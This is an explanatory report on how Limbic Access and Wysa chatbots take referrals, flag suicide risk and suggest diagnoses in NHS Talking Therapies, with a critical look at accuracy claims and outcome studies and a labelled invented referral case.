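# Chatbot intake and risk flagging in NHS Talking Therapies, and whether clinicians check it

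## How people enter NHS Talking Therapies and where a chatbot fits

NHS Talking Therapies for anxiety and depression is England's public psychological therapy service for adults. It started in 2008 as Improving Access to Psychological Therapies (IAPT), and the National Health Service (NHS) renamed it in 2023. People can refer themselves without seeing a doctor first, and in many areas they can now do so by typing answers to a chatbot. The chatbot collects their details and symptom scores, alerts staff to answers that suggest a risk of suicide or self-harm, and sends a summary to the clinician who will assess them. The two chatbots in wide use are Limbic Access, made by Limbic, and the Wysa Digital Referral Assistant, made by Wysa.

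The rulebook for the service is NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies for anxiety and depression Manual* (2018), last revised in March 2024 as version 7.1. That seems to be the latest edition, since NHS England's download page for it still showed March 2024 as the latest update at the end of August 2026.

### The service and its five steps

NHS Talking Therapies is for people whose depression or anxiety a single clinician can treat. This includes depression, generalised anxiety disorder, panic disorder, social anxiety disorder, obsessive-compulsive disorder, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), health anxiety and phobias. It does not cover people whose main problem is psychosis, bipolar disorder, a personality disorder or an eating disorder, who usually need a team. Suicidal thoughts and past attempts do not automatically rule a person out, and NHS England describes such thoughts as often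 part of anxiety and depression. However, someone with clear current plans or intent to act on suicidal thoughts should get help from a specialist service instead. The service therefore needs to find out, preferably early, which of these groups a new referral belongs to.

Referrals have been flat for three years. NHS England counted 1.83 million in 2023/24 and 1.81 million in 2024/25, and its *NHS Talking Therapies, for anxiety and depression, Annual reports, 2025-26* (2026) gives 1.81 million again for the year to March 2026. In that year, 1.17 million referrals led to access, which NHS England counts as a session that includes treatment, and 674,683 completed a course of treatment. These figures don't follow one group of people, so subtracting one from another gives only a rough estimate of how many people drop out at each stage. By that estimate, about 600,000 referrals a year never reach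 a treatment session. Some of these people don't attend, some have only an assessment, and services reject others based on the referral alone, before any appointment.

Those who stay enter a system of stepped care, in which services generally offer the least intrusive treatment likely to work and move people up if it fails. Psychological wellbeing practitioners (PWPs) deliver the lower step, mostly guided self-help drawn from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT). They train on programmes accredited by the British Psychological Society and also carry out many of the first assessments. High-intensity therapists provide the upper step. People with more severe depression, PTSD or social anxiety disorder should go straight to that step, so it is important to identify the problem correctly at the start. If a clinician records a depressed person with PTSD under the label (officially, the "problem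 descriptor") of "mixed anxiety and depression", that person may never receive the trauma-focused therapy they need.

NHS England divides the route to treatment into five steps:

1. **Presentation.** A person brings the problem to a GP, a hospital clinic or a community organisation.
2. **Referral.** One of those refers the person, or the person self-refers.
3. **Pathway starts.** The Talking Therapies service receives the referral.
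4. **Assessment.** A trained clinician assesses the person one-to-one.
5. **Next steps.** The person starts treatment or leaves the pathway, perhaps with advice or directions to another service.

Professional referral and self-referral can overlap, since a GP may tell a patient to self-refer or sit with them while they fill in the form. NHS England favours self-referral because it brings in patients whose ethnic mix is closer to that of the local population, and more people with conditions such as PTSD and social anxiety that other routes tend to miss. The NHS has since launched a national campaign urging adults to self-refer, as National Health Executive reported in *NHS launches major national mental health campaign for adults*.

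A chatbot is used around steps two and three, and the manual gives fairly little detail on what staff do there. The best description comes from a review of these products by an external assessment group (EAG) at the University of Liverpool. The EAG wrote it for the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments and technologies, and it appears in NICE's *Supporting documents for consultation* (2025). The EAG asked eight experts how services handle referrals. That is a small sample for a country with about 155 services, but nobody seems to have published a larger survey.

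The EAG draws on their answers to describe a stage it calls pre-assessment, also known as triage or screening. Staff use the referral to check three things: whether the person is at risk, whether they are eligible (mainly based on their age and where their GP is), and whether the service suits their problem. If the risk looks worrying, a health professional should contact the person and may tell them to call NHS crisis services. Everyone who passes these checks gets an initial clinical assessment, often by telephone, which generally lasts 45 to 60 minutes. The clinician reviews the referral information, screens for the conditions the service treats, chooses a problem descriptor and agrees a treatment plan. The clinician should also agree a safety plan with every patient, whatever their apparent risk.

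### What the scores measure

Most of the numbers in a referral come from two short questionnaires. The Patient Health Questionnaire, or PHQ-9, covers nine symptoms of depression over the past two weeks. The person rates each from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), for a total of 0 to 27. By convention, mild depression starts at 5, moderate at 10, moderately severe at 15 and severe at 20. The GAD-7 does the same for seven symptoms of anxiety, with a total of 0 to 21 and thresholds at 5, 10 and 15. NHS England counts a person as a clinical case if they score 10 or above on the PHQ-9, or 8 or above on the GAD-7. In 2022/23, patients whose main problem was depression had an average PHQ-9 score of 17.2, which is in the moderately severe range.

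Item 9 on the PHQ-9, the question that matters most for risk, covers how often the person has had thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting themselves. It combines a passive wish to be dead with thoughts of self-harm, which can be very different states. The answer gives only a frequency and doesn't cover plans or intent, which NHS England uses to separate people the service can treat from people it can't. A score of 1 might come from someone who had a fleeting thought last week or from someone who made a plan yesterday. The total can also miss risk, because a person could answer 3 on item 9, score low on everything else, and finish well under the cut-off of 10. Staff have to look at the answer to item 9 itself and then talk to the person.

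The GAD-7 was designed for generalised anxiety disorder, and it omits the central symptoms of several other conditions, such as the intrusive memories of PTSD. A sizeable share of people disabled by social anxiety score below its threshold. NHS England therefore wants clinicians to add an anxiety disorder specific measure (ADSM), a questionnaire for the condition they suspect.

According to the EAG's report for NICE, staff should collect the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 again if the assessment takes place more than two weeks after the person first completed them. *Mental Health Services* (Ahmed, 2026), a health minister's written answer to Parliament, put the average wait between referral and first appointment at 21.5 days in 2024/25. Clinicians should therefore ask many people item 9 again, whatever the chatbot recorded. This is a safeguard if clinicians do it, but it doesn't protect people during the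 three-week wait. At the end of 2025, 118,988 open referrals were still waiting for a first appointment. NHS England tells services to have a system for spotting and acting on risk in questionnaires that people complete remotely before a session, even if they then miss the appointment.

### Three versions of triage

Who reads the answers during that wait depends on the service. The EAG's experts described three arrangements.

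In some services, staff contact the person and book an assessment, and the clinician checks risk, eligibility and suitability during that appointment rather than in a separate check.

In other services, an administrator goes through the referrals. If something looks like a red flag, such as a sign that the person may need urgent care, the administrator passes the referral to a health professional. Otherwise the person gets an invitation to book. A clinician sees the worrying cases early, provided that the administrator recognises them. A chatbot's alert presumably matters a lot here, since it may determine whether a clinician looks at the referral at all before the appointment.

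Elsewhere, a health professional screens each referral before anyone offers an assessment. *Trafford Talking Therapies Criteria 2023* (2023), from the local mental health trust, GMMH, describes this process in Trafford, Greater Manchester. Senior psychological wellbeing practitioners (PWPs) screened every referral and put suitable people forward for a 20 to 30 minute telephone appointment covering the standard questionnaires, medication, risk and goals.

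Commenting on the EAG's draft, an NHS England official objected that clinicians assess risk one-to-one with the patient and that it wouldn't usually be possible to do so beforehand. The EAG kept its text, replying that local practice varies. The official's description matches services that leave everything to the appointment, but it doesn't match Trafford well. The EAG also writes that staff always prioritise risk at pre-assessment, which is hard to reconcile with services where staff don't look at it until the assessment itself.

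Even when a professional reads the referral, the reading can be brief. One of the EAG's experts estimated 3 minutes for an ordinary referral and 5 for one from Limbic Access, perhaps because there is more to read. Two others thought 10 minutes or more was normal without a chatbot, and longer if they saw a risk. These are estimates from three people, so they show only that experienced staff mean quite different tasks by "triage".

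"Clinician review" can therefore mean different things in different services. NICE's summary of the Wysa product states that the software flags cases by criteria the service sets and that a clinician reviews each case. In a service like Trafford's, that could mean a senior practitioner reads the answers before anyone books an appointment. In a service with no separate triage, it could mean a PWP opens the summary three weeks later, as the phone call begins. Only the earlier review can catch someone who is in danger the week they answer the chatbot's questions.

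Some referrals may get no clinical reading at all. One of the EAG's experts, whose service uses Limbic Access, reported that the chatbot had directed 664 of 3,301 referrals elsewhere "at the front door" since it went live. The expert counted this as a benefit because the triage clinician did not have to read them. Many were probably from people of the wrong age or from outside the area, though the expert gave no breakdown. According to NICE's *Committee discussion*, clinical experts said that triaging people out without a formal clinical assessment does not fit the manual, and the companies replied that their products do not automatically exclude anyone. The EAG, however, found that services can set the software to redirect ineligible people automatically. The disagreement may be over whether redirecting people counts as excluding them, a distinction that probably matters less to those people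 than to the companies.

### What a digital front door may and may not do

NICE calls these products digital front door technologies. Its *Information about the technologies* follows the manual in defining them as tools that "collect advance screening information about possible presenting problems" to inform the assessment and make it easier. That definition could include anything from an online form upwards, but NICE evaluated only products that analyse a person's first answers and ask further questions in response. It has since conditionally approved Limbic Access and the Wysa assistant while services gather more evidence.

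The manual also bars services from allocating a problem descriptor "until a full clinician-led assessment has taken place". A chatbot can report that someone's answers resemble panic disorder, but a clinician has to decide whether the person has it. Limbic Access suggests likely problem descriptors, and NICE left that function out of its evaluation because of this rule. Treatment also has to wait for the assessment. When it planned the evaluation, NICE noted that digital tools in some areas were letting people start online therapy before any clinician had assessed them, in breach of the manual.

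The rule only governs the order of events, though, so a clinician can comply while doing very little. They could read the chatbot's suggestion, ask a few questions that fit it and record the same label. The record would look identical if they had started from scratch and reached that label independently.

NICE reported that about 40% of Talking Therapies services used Limbic Access in 2025. Limbic claims on an undated page of its website to have "served 45%" of services, which could include former customers. Wysa told the EAG that it was working with 28 services, or 18% of the EAG's total of 155. Not everyone in these services uses the chatbot, because people can still enter in other ways. The EAG thought that between 41% and 63% of the 11,801 yearly referrals to an average service might come through a digital front door.

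If Limbic's customers are of average size, that works out at roughly 300,000 to 460,000 people a year for Limbic alone. The true figure may well be lower, because the company's website gives a running total of just over 500,000 patients, which would be little more than a year's work at that rate. The website calls these intakes "clinical assessments", a term NICE keeps for the appointment with a clinician. Even at half the estimate, a chatbot would be taking the first account of suicidal thoughts from 150,000 to 230,000 people a year, and services differ a great deal in who reads that account and when.

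The safety of chatbot intake depends on how often a person at serious risk completes it without a flag, or with a flag that nobody acts on in time. It also depends on clinicians looking beyond the chatbot's report, since a clinician who accepts it as is may not notice what it missed.

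## What the chatbots ask, flag and pass to staff

Clinicians can only re-examine the information that reaches them, and that depends on which questions a chatbot asks, in what order, and which answers it turns into a label. Limbic Access is the easiest product to describe, because Limbic's own researchers have published papers about it. *Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency* (Rollwage, Habicht and colleagues, 2023) describes how a referral worked in 2021 and 2022. *AI-driven mental health decision support linked to clinician resilience and preparedness* (Mircea, McFadyen and colleagues, 2026) describes the summary that clinicians have received more recently.

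### From the first question to the referral

The chatbot opens in a chat window on the service's website and checks eligibility first. It directs anyone outside the service's age range or area to another service and ends the chat. Rollwage and colleagues explain that this check comes first so that people don't complete a whole referral for nothing. It also means that ineligible people leave before the chatbot asks about suicidal thoughts. If this order applied at the service whose chatbot redirected a fifth of its referrals, most of those people probably never saw the question about suicidal thoughts.

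Eligible people then give their contact and demographic details. The chatbot now has enough to submit a referral, and it asks whether they would also like to answer questions about their mental health, a step Rollwage and colleagues call the checkpoint. People who decline are still referred. NICE wants people to have this choice, and its evaluation plan specified that they should be able to give the details to the clinician instead.

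Those who carry on fill in the PHQ-9, the GAD-7 and the Work and Social Adjustment Scale (WSAS), answer some screening questions, and describe the problem in their own words. The WSAS asks how much the problem interferes with five areas of life, such as work and close relationships, and is scored from 0 to 40.

Rollwage and colleagues looked at 21,546 people who used the chatbot at nine services run by one provider, Everyturn Mental Health. Of these, 20,860 gave all the clinical information and 686 (3.2%) did not. If the same share held across 150,000 to 230,000 chatbot referrals a year, roughly 5,000 to 7,000 people would arrive with their clinical answers missing or incomplete. Some of them would have answered item 9 and skipped something else, but staff still need to be able to tell a blank from a score of 0.

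Mircea and colleagues write that referrals by other routes usually add only basic details and a short free-text description to the record, with little standardised information about symptoms or risk. If so, even an incomplete chatbot referral may contain about as much information as an ordinary one.

The answers can also shape a person's care before a clinician reads them. Everyturn used severity scores and risk factors to set the length of assessments, booking longer slots for complex or severe cases and sometimes shorter ones for mild cases. Digital Marketplace's *Limbic Access AI conversational chatbot for mental health e-triage*, the product's entry in a government purchasing catalogue, advertises "smart-tags" that send each referral to the relevant member of staff. Limbic (2025) states in its UK privacy policy that it does not currently use automated decisions that affect people's care.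 This may be accurate, because each service chooses what to do with the scores. But a person who plays down their symptoms to the chatbot could get a shorter appointment, which leaves the clinician less time to find out how severe those symptoms are.

### How a referral gets a risk tag

The summary opens with a label marking it as a Limbic referral and a tag giving the person's risk as high or low. Limbic Access appears to base the tag on the item 9 score, words in the free text that suggest risk, and the person's answer when the chatbot asks whether they can keep themselves safe.

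These inputs cover some of each other's gaps. A person might answer "not at all" to item 9 and then write about wanting to die, which the word check could catch. The question about keeping safe also gets closer to intent than item 9 does. But all three rely on what the person chooses to disclose. Someone who has decided to die, or who fears what the service will do if they admit it, has a reason to say they can keep themselves safe.

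Word checks are known to miss warning signs such as "I've started giving my things away", which contains no alarming words, and to flag denials such as "I would never kill myself, because of my kids". Software that interprets whole sentences could do better, and Limbic may have moved in that direction. The NHS Innovation Accelerator, a scheme that promotes new technologies in the health service, says Limbic Access uses deep learning to sort patients by risk. Limbic's research list also includes a 2023 conference paper, *Improving Crisis Detection in Mental Health Patients with NLP Machine Learning Models*. Neither source shows how the live product handles a worrying sentence.

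Limbic offers automatic translation into any language but disclaims responsibility for its full accuracy (*The most proven AI in mental healthcare*). If the risk check runs on translated text, a mistranslation could hide a risk or cause the check to flag one that isn't there.

When someone's answers indicate acute risk, such as an intention to kill themselves, the chatbot immediately directs them to emergency services and sends a "crisis alert" to the Talking Therapies service, according to Mircea and colleagues. A distressed person may not follow the directions, so it matters how soon staff read the alert. A sponsored article in HSJ, a magazine for health service managers, reports that 40% of self-referrals to Living Well Consortium, a Birmingham provider that uses Limbic Access, come outside working hours. An alert sent at 2am on a Saturday may go unread until Monday unless the service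 has arranged cover.

The PHQ-9 and GAD-7 cut-offs are public, and Limbic has published the rule for choosing extra questionnaires, but the risk thresholds are much harder to find. Mircea and colleagues give no item 9 score that triggers a tag, no list of risk words and no rule for combining the three inputs. NICE mentions "risk levels" in its product description without defining them.

The same answers could get a high or low tag, depending on the missing rule. Someone who scores 1 on item 9 but answers that they can keep themselves safe would be tagged high if any score above 0 counts as high risk, but low if the tag depends mainly on the question about keeping safe. Both rules are plausible, and a clinician who doesn't know which one applies can't tell how much reassurance to take from a "low" tag.

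The article about Living Well Consortium reports that 12% of incoming patients "are now flagged for risk". A rule that flagged every score above 0 would probably catch more than that, because thoughts of death or self-harm are common in people with depression. The service gets about 11,000 referrals a year, so 12% would be about 25 flags a week, or closer to 10 if the figure covers only people who used the chatbot. Staff could read either number of flags carefully. But the article doesn't say how many of the flagged patients were in danger, or how many of the other 88% were.

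### What the 93% measures

Limbic Access also lists the problems a person is likely to have. Limbic's *Improving the Quality of Clinical Assessments in Talking Therapies Through Machine Learning* (2024) explains how:

1. A machine-learning model takes in the person's free text, questionnaire scores, demographic details and some "behavioural indicators", which Limbic doesn't define there.
2. It gives each of eight common diagnostic categories a probability and ranks them from most to least likely.
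3. The chatbot administers the relevant anxiety questionnaires (ADSMs) for the top two.
4. A further step, which Limbic calls "Clinical Logic", uses the new scores to produce a primary and a secondary presenting problem for the clinician.

Limbic's best-known number comes from the second step. When the company announced the product's medical device certification, Carrington (2023), in *AI mental health chatbot that predicts disorders becomes first in world*, wrote that it could "predict mental health disorders with an accuracy rate of 93%". Most readers would take this to mean that the software names the right disorder 93% of the time. Limbic's technical definition is looser:

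accuracy = people whose actual diagnosis the model ranked first or second ÷ all people tested

The "actual diagnosis" is the one the clinician recorded. Limbic tested the model on existing patient records, on a later group of patients to check it on new cases, and on people using the live product.

| Dataset | People | Diagnosis in the top two |
|---|---|---|
| Historical | 18,278 | 93.5% |
| Prospective | 2,557 | 94.2% |
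| Live | 890 | 92.47% |

The model's consistency across the three groups is encouraging, because models often do worse on new patients than on the data used to develop them. The live group is small, but its margin of error is only about 1.7 percentage points either way.

Top-two accuracy is a sensible measure for choosing which extra questionnaires to give, but it doesn't show how often the model's first choice was right. A model that ranked the correct diagnosis first for 60% of people and second for 33% would score 93%, as would one that ranked it first for 90% and second for 3%. The baseline is also higher than it may seem. Picking two of the eight categories at random would score 25% if they were equally common, and always picking the two most common would score higher if they weren't.

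Limbic's advertising now goes further than the 2024 white paper, which claimed only that the software matched trained clinicians. Limbic's page for Talking Therapies services gives a figure of "92% diagnostic reliability", and its *Our Science* has "92% diagnostic accuracy (more accurate than humans)". It is hard to see how agreement with clinicians' recorded diagnoses could show that software is better than clinicians, because every disagreement counts against the software. Showing that would require comparing both with an independent and more careful diagnosis.

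Some of the agreement in the live figure could also come from clinicians following the software, if they saw its suggestions before recording a diagnosis. The live figure is slightly lower than the other two, so there is no sign of a big effect, but the comparison can't rule one out because it is between different groups of patients.

In its comments on NICE's draft guidance, NHS England similarly objected that the plan for gathering more evidence did not require anyone to collect and compare diagnoses. It called this "unacceptable" and rejected the idea that better overall outcomes would prove that diagnosis had improved.

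The advertised accuracy measures how often the model's top two diagnoses include the clinician's, not how well the chatbot detects suicide risk. Suppose that 1,000 people use a chatbot and 20 of them are in serious danger (these numbers are invented). If the model's top two include the clinician's diagnosis for 930 people, including all 20, the advertised accuracy is 93% whether the risk tag picks out 19 of the 20 or only 4. A man with depression and a plan to end his life counts as a success if the model ranks depression first, even if the software missed the plan.

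Even 93% accuracy at detecting risk itself would not mean much on its own. If 20 of 1,000 people were in danger, a tool that tagged everyone as low risk would be 98% accurate and miss all 20. The useful figures are how many of the 20 a tool flags and how many of the other 980 it flags by mistake.

### Limbic Access before and after 2023

Limbic Access had no diagnostic model, or any other machine learning, before 2023. It asked a set of questions in a chat window, added up the scores and sent them to the service. The Health Research Authority's *Conversational information collection tool to access talk therapy*, an official summary of a Limbic research project, describes the researchers' plan to train models that would predict diagnoses.

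A later trial compared the two versions. Veeva, which republishes trial records, lists 5,400 participants in two groups. One group used the standard chatbot, which collected the PHQ-9, the GAD-7 and other basic information. The other group answered the same questions, and then a model predicted each person's most likely problem and selected up to two extra anxiety questionnaires for the chatbot to give them. NICE expected the trial to finish in December 2024. This design is more useful than a comparison with phone calls or web forms because the groups differ only in the model and the questionnaires it selects.

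The distinction affects how to read Limbic's evidence. Rollwage and colleagues compared 21,568 people who used the chatbot with 43,294 who came by other routes. Their data end in August 2022, so despite having "Conversational AI" in its title, the paper is a study of collecting questionnaires early through a chat window. Rollwage and colleagues attribute much of the benefit they found to clinicians having that information before the assessment. Carrington's announcement puts the 93% beside results from "more than 60,000 referrals", such as a 23.5% cut in assessment time. Those referrals are probably much the same data. If so, the announcement presents a machine-learning model alongside benefits that patients got without it.

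### Wysa and Censeo

The Wysa Digital Referral Assistant asks the referral questions first and redirects people whose age or GP location makes them ineligible. The local service then accepts or rejects the referral, and only people it accepts go on to the PHQ-9, GAD-7 and WSAS. While they answer, the chatbot offers them mindfulness exercises. It then writes a summary with any risk flags into the patient record.

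With this order, if the service takes two days to accept a referral, a person in danger waits two days before the chatbot asks item 9. If they never return for the second part, the service has only their referral details.

Wysa appears to look for risk in free text by combining language processing, which is designed to interpret what a sentence means, with matching against a list of set phrases. The combination makes sense because a phrase list reliably catches the exact expressions on it, and language processing may catch wording that nobody thought to include. It leaves open what the software does when the two methods give different results.

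Each service sets its own criteria for Wysa's flags, so there may be no single threshold to publish. The same answers could be flagged in one county but not in the next, and the service would have to explain why. Local control lets a service match its flags to the number of staff who can respond to them. It also lets a busy service raise the threshold to reduce its flags, and a clinician who moves between services may not notice that the thresholds differ.

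Censeo, made by Psyomics, follows rules that people wrote in advance, so the same answers always lead to the same next question and the same result. In principle, a service could trace every flag back to the rule that produced it, which is much harder with a machine-learning model. However, the rules only cover what their writers anticipated. Censeo was not one of the three products NICE considered. The third was AskFirst, made by Sensely, and NICE made no recommendation on it because the company supplied no information.

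### Whether a large language model asks the questions

A large language model (LLM), the technology behind general chatbots such as ChatGPT, could hold a much freer conversation than the systems described so far. But it could also reword a standard question or say something unsafe. The evidence on whether Limbic uses an LLM for NHS referrals is mixed.

Limbic's website suggests that Limbic Access uses a large language model. The company describes its own AI as sitting between users and "a large language model (LLM) conversational interface", and repeats this description in a list of frequently asked questions that is largely about Limbic Access. According to *Our Science*, this layer processes everything a user types before anything else happens. If someone seems to be at risk, it can refer them to a human instead of letting the LLM reply. It also screens whatever the LLM writes.

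Other documents suggest otherwise, or at least don't confirm it. Mircea and colleagues describe a chatbot that takes free text, buttons and checkboxes and uses machine learning to infer diagnoses, but they don't mention an LLM. The UK privacy policy for Limbic Access names four technology suppliers, none of them listed as providing a language model. But one is Amazon Web Services, which also offers access to such models, so the list doesn't rule one out. Limbic mentions "generative chat" only for its therapy product. The company also sells to American healthcare providers, and its website may describe the version they get.

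Limbic probably now has LLM technology across its range, and NHS intake probably uses either none of it or a tightly controlled version. NICE describes Wysa's triage as "AI-supported" without mentioning an LLM, and Censeo's rules don't need one. A service can ask its supplier whether its chatbot uses an LLM, but patients have no easy way to find out, even though NICE's evaluation plan specified that the use of AI should be transparent to them.

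### One referral from start to finish

The following case is invented, and so are its scores and probabilities. The layout follows the description by Mircea and colleagues.

Maya is 31 and refers herself late on a Tuesday evening. She lives in the right area, gives her contact details and agrees to answer the clinical questions. She scores 17 on the PHQ-9 (including 1 on item 9), 12 on the GAD-7 and 21 on the WSAS. In the free-text box she writes that she has had nightmares since a car crash in the spring and no longer drives. She adds that on some nights she thinks her family would be better off without her. The chatbot asks whether she can keep herself safe, and she answers yes.

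The model gives depression a probability of 48%, PTSD 31% and generalised anxiety disorder 12%, with the other five categories sharing the remaining 9%. Of the two most likely, depression is already covered by the PHQ-9, so the chatbot adds only a PTSD questionnaire, the PCL-5, which is scored from 0 to 80 with a usual cut-off of around 32. Maya scores 44, which is high enough for the software to list PTSD first.

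| Part of the summary | Maya's entry |
|---|---|
| Source | Limbic referral |
| Risk level | Low |
| Primary presenting problem | PTSD |
| Secondary presenting problem | Depression |
| What she expects from support | "To sleep and to drive again" |
| Scores above the clinical threshold | Depression, general anxiety, PTSD |
| Problem she considers the main one | Low mood |
| Questionnaire scores | PHQ-9 17, GAD-7 12, WSAS 21, PCL-5 44 |
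| Personal details | Contact and demographic information |

The extra questionnaire was useful here because Maya thinks her main problem is low mood, and a hurried clinician might have agreed and never offered her trauma-focused therapy. If the clinician confirms PTSD, her case will also count towards the 93%, even though the model ranked PTSD second.

The risk entry is less helpful. The clinician reads "low" near the top, before any scores, and the PHQ-9 total of 17 doesn't show that Maya scored 1 on item 9. The clinician would have to open the individual answers and find the sentence about her family to see why the tag might deserve a second look. If Maya had answered no to the question about keeping safe, the chatbot would probably have directed her to emergency help, sent the service a crisis alert and tagged her as high risk, even though every score in the table would have been the same.

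## The case that chatbot intake strengthens the clinician's judgement

If Maya had come through her GP or a basic web form, the clinician might have started the call knowing only her contact details and a line about low mood, and nobody at the service would have asked her about suicidal thoughts before then. Supporters of chatbot intake can therefore argue that the "low" tag doesn't have to be right every time. A clinician will speak to Maya either way, and now has her scores, her answer to item 9 and her own words about her family.

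Limbic's researchers believe that chatbot intake strengthens the clinician's judgement, as do managers and clinicians at services that use Limbic's chatbot. NICE's committee accepted enough of this case to approve two intake chatbots conditionally.

### What a chatbot adds to a referral

According to Rollwage and colleagues, nearly everyone who refers themselves through the chatbot completes the PHQ-9 and GAD-7, which Talking Therapies services don't usually collect at that point. The chatbot asks everyone who gets that far the same questions in the same words, and Limbic advertises that its product will "standardise risk identification and signposting". A person taking referrals by phone might skip the question about suicide because the caller sounds cheerful or it's the end of a long shift. Clinical experts told NICE that less experienced staff often collect too little routine information,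 and that this leads to incorrect diagnoses.

The chatbot is also available at any hour. Someone who decides to ask for help at 2am may have changed their mind by the time the phone lines open.

The clinician then has less form-filling to do during the assessment. Adam Ottley-Porter, a PWP quoted on Limbic's website, says he can concentrate on supporting the client "without worrying too much about missed information". Mabel Newman of Living Well Consortium, also quoted there, says she feels less rushed. Limbic chose these testimonials, but clinicians surveyed by Mircea and colleagues also reported feeling better prepared.

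Supporters could also make more of the fact that a clinician who asks about suicidal thoughts again on the phone has two answers, given at different times and in different ways. If someone scored 2 on item 9 late at night and says on the phone that they've had no such thoughts, the clinician can ask what changed. With an ordinary referral, the clinician would have only the reassuring answer.

Standard questions also have a drawback, because a badly chosen risk threshold repeats the same mistake for everyone, whereas staff who take referrals by phone make different mistakes from one another. A service could correct the threshold for everyone at once, but only after somebody noticed the problem.

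### Whether people tell a computer more

The risk questions only help if people answer them honestly. Rollwage and colleagues write that patients are more likely to report severe symptoms through digital tools, citing a 2015 study of a smartphone app that gave the PHQ-9 to people with major depression. This is plausible, since someone who is ashamed of wanting to die may find it easier to tick a box than to tell a stranger. *Developing, Implementing, and Evaluating an Artificial Intelligence–Guided Mental Health Resource Navigation Chatbot*, a paper about a chatbot for health care workers, also cites research in which patients were more comfortable disclosing sensitive health information to a device than to a human. It adds that the question needs further analysis in mental health care.

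This is fairly weak evidence for a claim about suicidal thoughts. People can feel more comfortable without disclosing more, and a higher PHQ-9 total could come from the questions about sleep or appetite. In a better test, a chatbot and a clinician would each ask the same people the same question about suicide, in random order, and researchers would compare both answers with a longer interview.

Even if people are franker without a human present, a chatbot may not be necessary. In *An AI chatbot for talking therapy referrals*, a commentary in *Nature Medicine*, Sin (2024) points out that an ordinary web form doesn't involve a human either. A service could add the PHQ-9 to its web form and offer the same privacy. Sin suggests that a chatbot's encouraging prompts may still keep people going through a long list of difficult questions. That is plausible, but it concerns whether people finish the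 form rather than how honestly they answer.

NICE surveyed 433 people who had used Talking Therapies, and 82% were willing to use digital technology before an assessment, but others said they struggled to talk about symptoms digitally and would rather speak to a professional in person. NICE's committee also noted that people experiencing domestic violence may avoid digital services because they worry about confidentiality.

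When Limbic's researchers asked 32 former patients to try the chatbot, 12 said the number of questions felt long and potentially overwhelming, and 8 found the questions emotionally heavy. Rollwage and colleagues contrast this with feedback from 42,332 real users, of whom 89% were positive and 4% negative, with no category of complaints about length or emotional content. But users gave that feedback at the end of the referral, so it excludes anyone who found the questions too upsetting to finish, and some of those people may have been at high risk.

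### The results at Everyturn

The most detailed evidence for the supporters' case comes from Rollwage and colleagues' study of Everyturn's nine services. Between November 2021 and August 2022, it covered 64,862 patients, a third of whom used the chatbot. The rest came through web forms, phone calls, GPs and other primary care services. Chatbot users did better on all six outcomes.

| Outcome | Chatbot | Other routes |
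|---|---|---|
| Length of assessment | 41.6 minutes | 54.4 minutes |
| Wait for assessment | 15.2 days | 17.4 days |
| Wait for first treatment session | 75.6 days | 80.6 days |
| Dropped out | 21.9% | 26.7% |
| Changed treatment level | 5.8% | 10.5% |
| Reliably recovered | 58.0% | 27.4% |

All six differences were statistically significant, and they remained so when Rollwage and colleagues adjusted for severity. For the later outcomes, they also adjusted for earlier ones, such as waiting time. With this many patients, chance is very unlikely to explain the differences. It is harder to tell whether the chatbot caused them, because patients (or their GPs) chose the route.

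Chatbot users were less severely ill to begin with, as measured by their average level of treatment (1.5, compared with 1.69 for everyone else). Rollwage and colleagues used this level to adjust for severity, which weakens the adjustment. The level is a coarse measure, since two people at the same level could have PHQ-9 scores of 11 and 19. Clinicians also decide the level after the assessment, so the chatbot's information could have influenced it. Adjusting for each person's starting PHQ-9 score would have been better, but services don't usually collect one at referral from people who come by other routes.

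The shorter assessments have a simpler possible explanation. Because Everyturn booked shorter slots for some milder cases, part of the 12.7 minutes saved may reflect the booking system and not a faster conversation. The study does offer some evidence that the information itself helped. Rollwage and colleagues compared chatbot users who gave all the clinical information with the 3% who didn't:

| Outcome | Chatbot, full clinical information | Chatbot, incomplete information | Other routes |
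|---|---|---|---|
| Length of assessment | 40.6 minutes | 52.8 minutes | 54.4 minutes |
| Wait for assessment | 15.0 days | 20.2 days | 17.4 days |
| Reliably recovered | 58.7% | 46.9% | 27.4% |

Assessments without the full information took almost as long as those for people who never used the chatbot, as supporters would predict. The two groups of chatbot users were similar in age, gender, ethnicity, disability, severity and previous treatment. However, Everyturn also had less information for deciding whether someone could have a shorter slot, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the two explanations.

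Rollwage and colleagues think people waited less time for an assessment because Everyturn let them book their own appointment through the chatbot once they had answered all the clinical questions. They note that the service needed the answer to item 9 of the PHQ-9 before it could offer the right type of appointment. The shorter wait probably has little to do with clinicians being better informed, and a web form with a PHQ-9 and a calendar might also have achieved it.

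Rollwage and colleagues treat fewer changes of treatment level as a sign of more accurate assessment. This is partly reasonable, since a patient placed at the right level shouldn't need to move. But some moves up are a normal part of stepped care, and milder patients are less likely to need one. A patient also stays at the same level if nobody reconsiders the placement. Having the full clinical information made no significant difference to how often patients changed level, although only 153 people without it had finished treatment, too few to detect a modest effect. Rollwage and colleagues also suggest that the information was too general, because it mostly covered depression, generalised anxiety and how well people were coping.

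The recovery figures are the most impressive and the hardest to accept. Patients counted as reliably recovered if they improved by a set number of points and finished below the clinical cut-off, and finishing below it is easier for someone who starts closer to it. The 27.4% recovery rate for other routes is also strangely low, since nationally a little under half of patients who finish treatment reliably recover. Rollwage (2024) corrected only an error about one author and did not change the figure.

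Even on the study's own numbers, better-informed clinicians can't explain most of the 30.6-point gap in recovery rates between chatbot users and everyone else. Chatbot users with incomplete information recovered at a rate of 46.9%, 19.5 percentage points above the 27.4% for other routes. The rate was another 11.8 points higher among those with full information. So nearly two-thirds of the gap seems to come from something else, most likely differences between the people who used the chatbot and those who didn't. The 46.9% is based on only 153 people, but its margin of error is about 8 points either way, far less than the 19.5-point difference.

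Rollwage and colleagues acknowledge that chatbot users may have been more motivated than people whose GPs referred them, but reply that in a separate study, services that adopted the chatbot improved their recovery rates compared with similar services that didn't. If the chatbot only attracted people who were going to recover anyway, a service's overall rate wouldn't change. This is a good argument that the chatbot, or something else that services did when they introduced it, had some effect. But the gain was only about 3 percentage points. If a third of a service's patients really went from a 27% chance of recovery to 58%, its overall rate would rise by about 10 points. Limbic's own researchers also conducted both studies.

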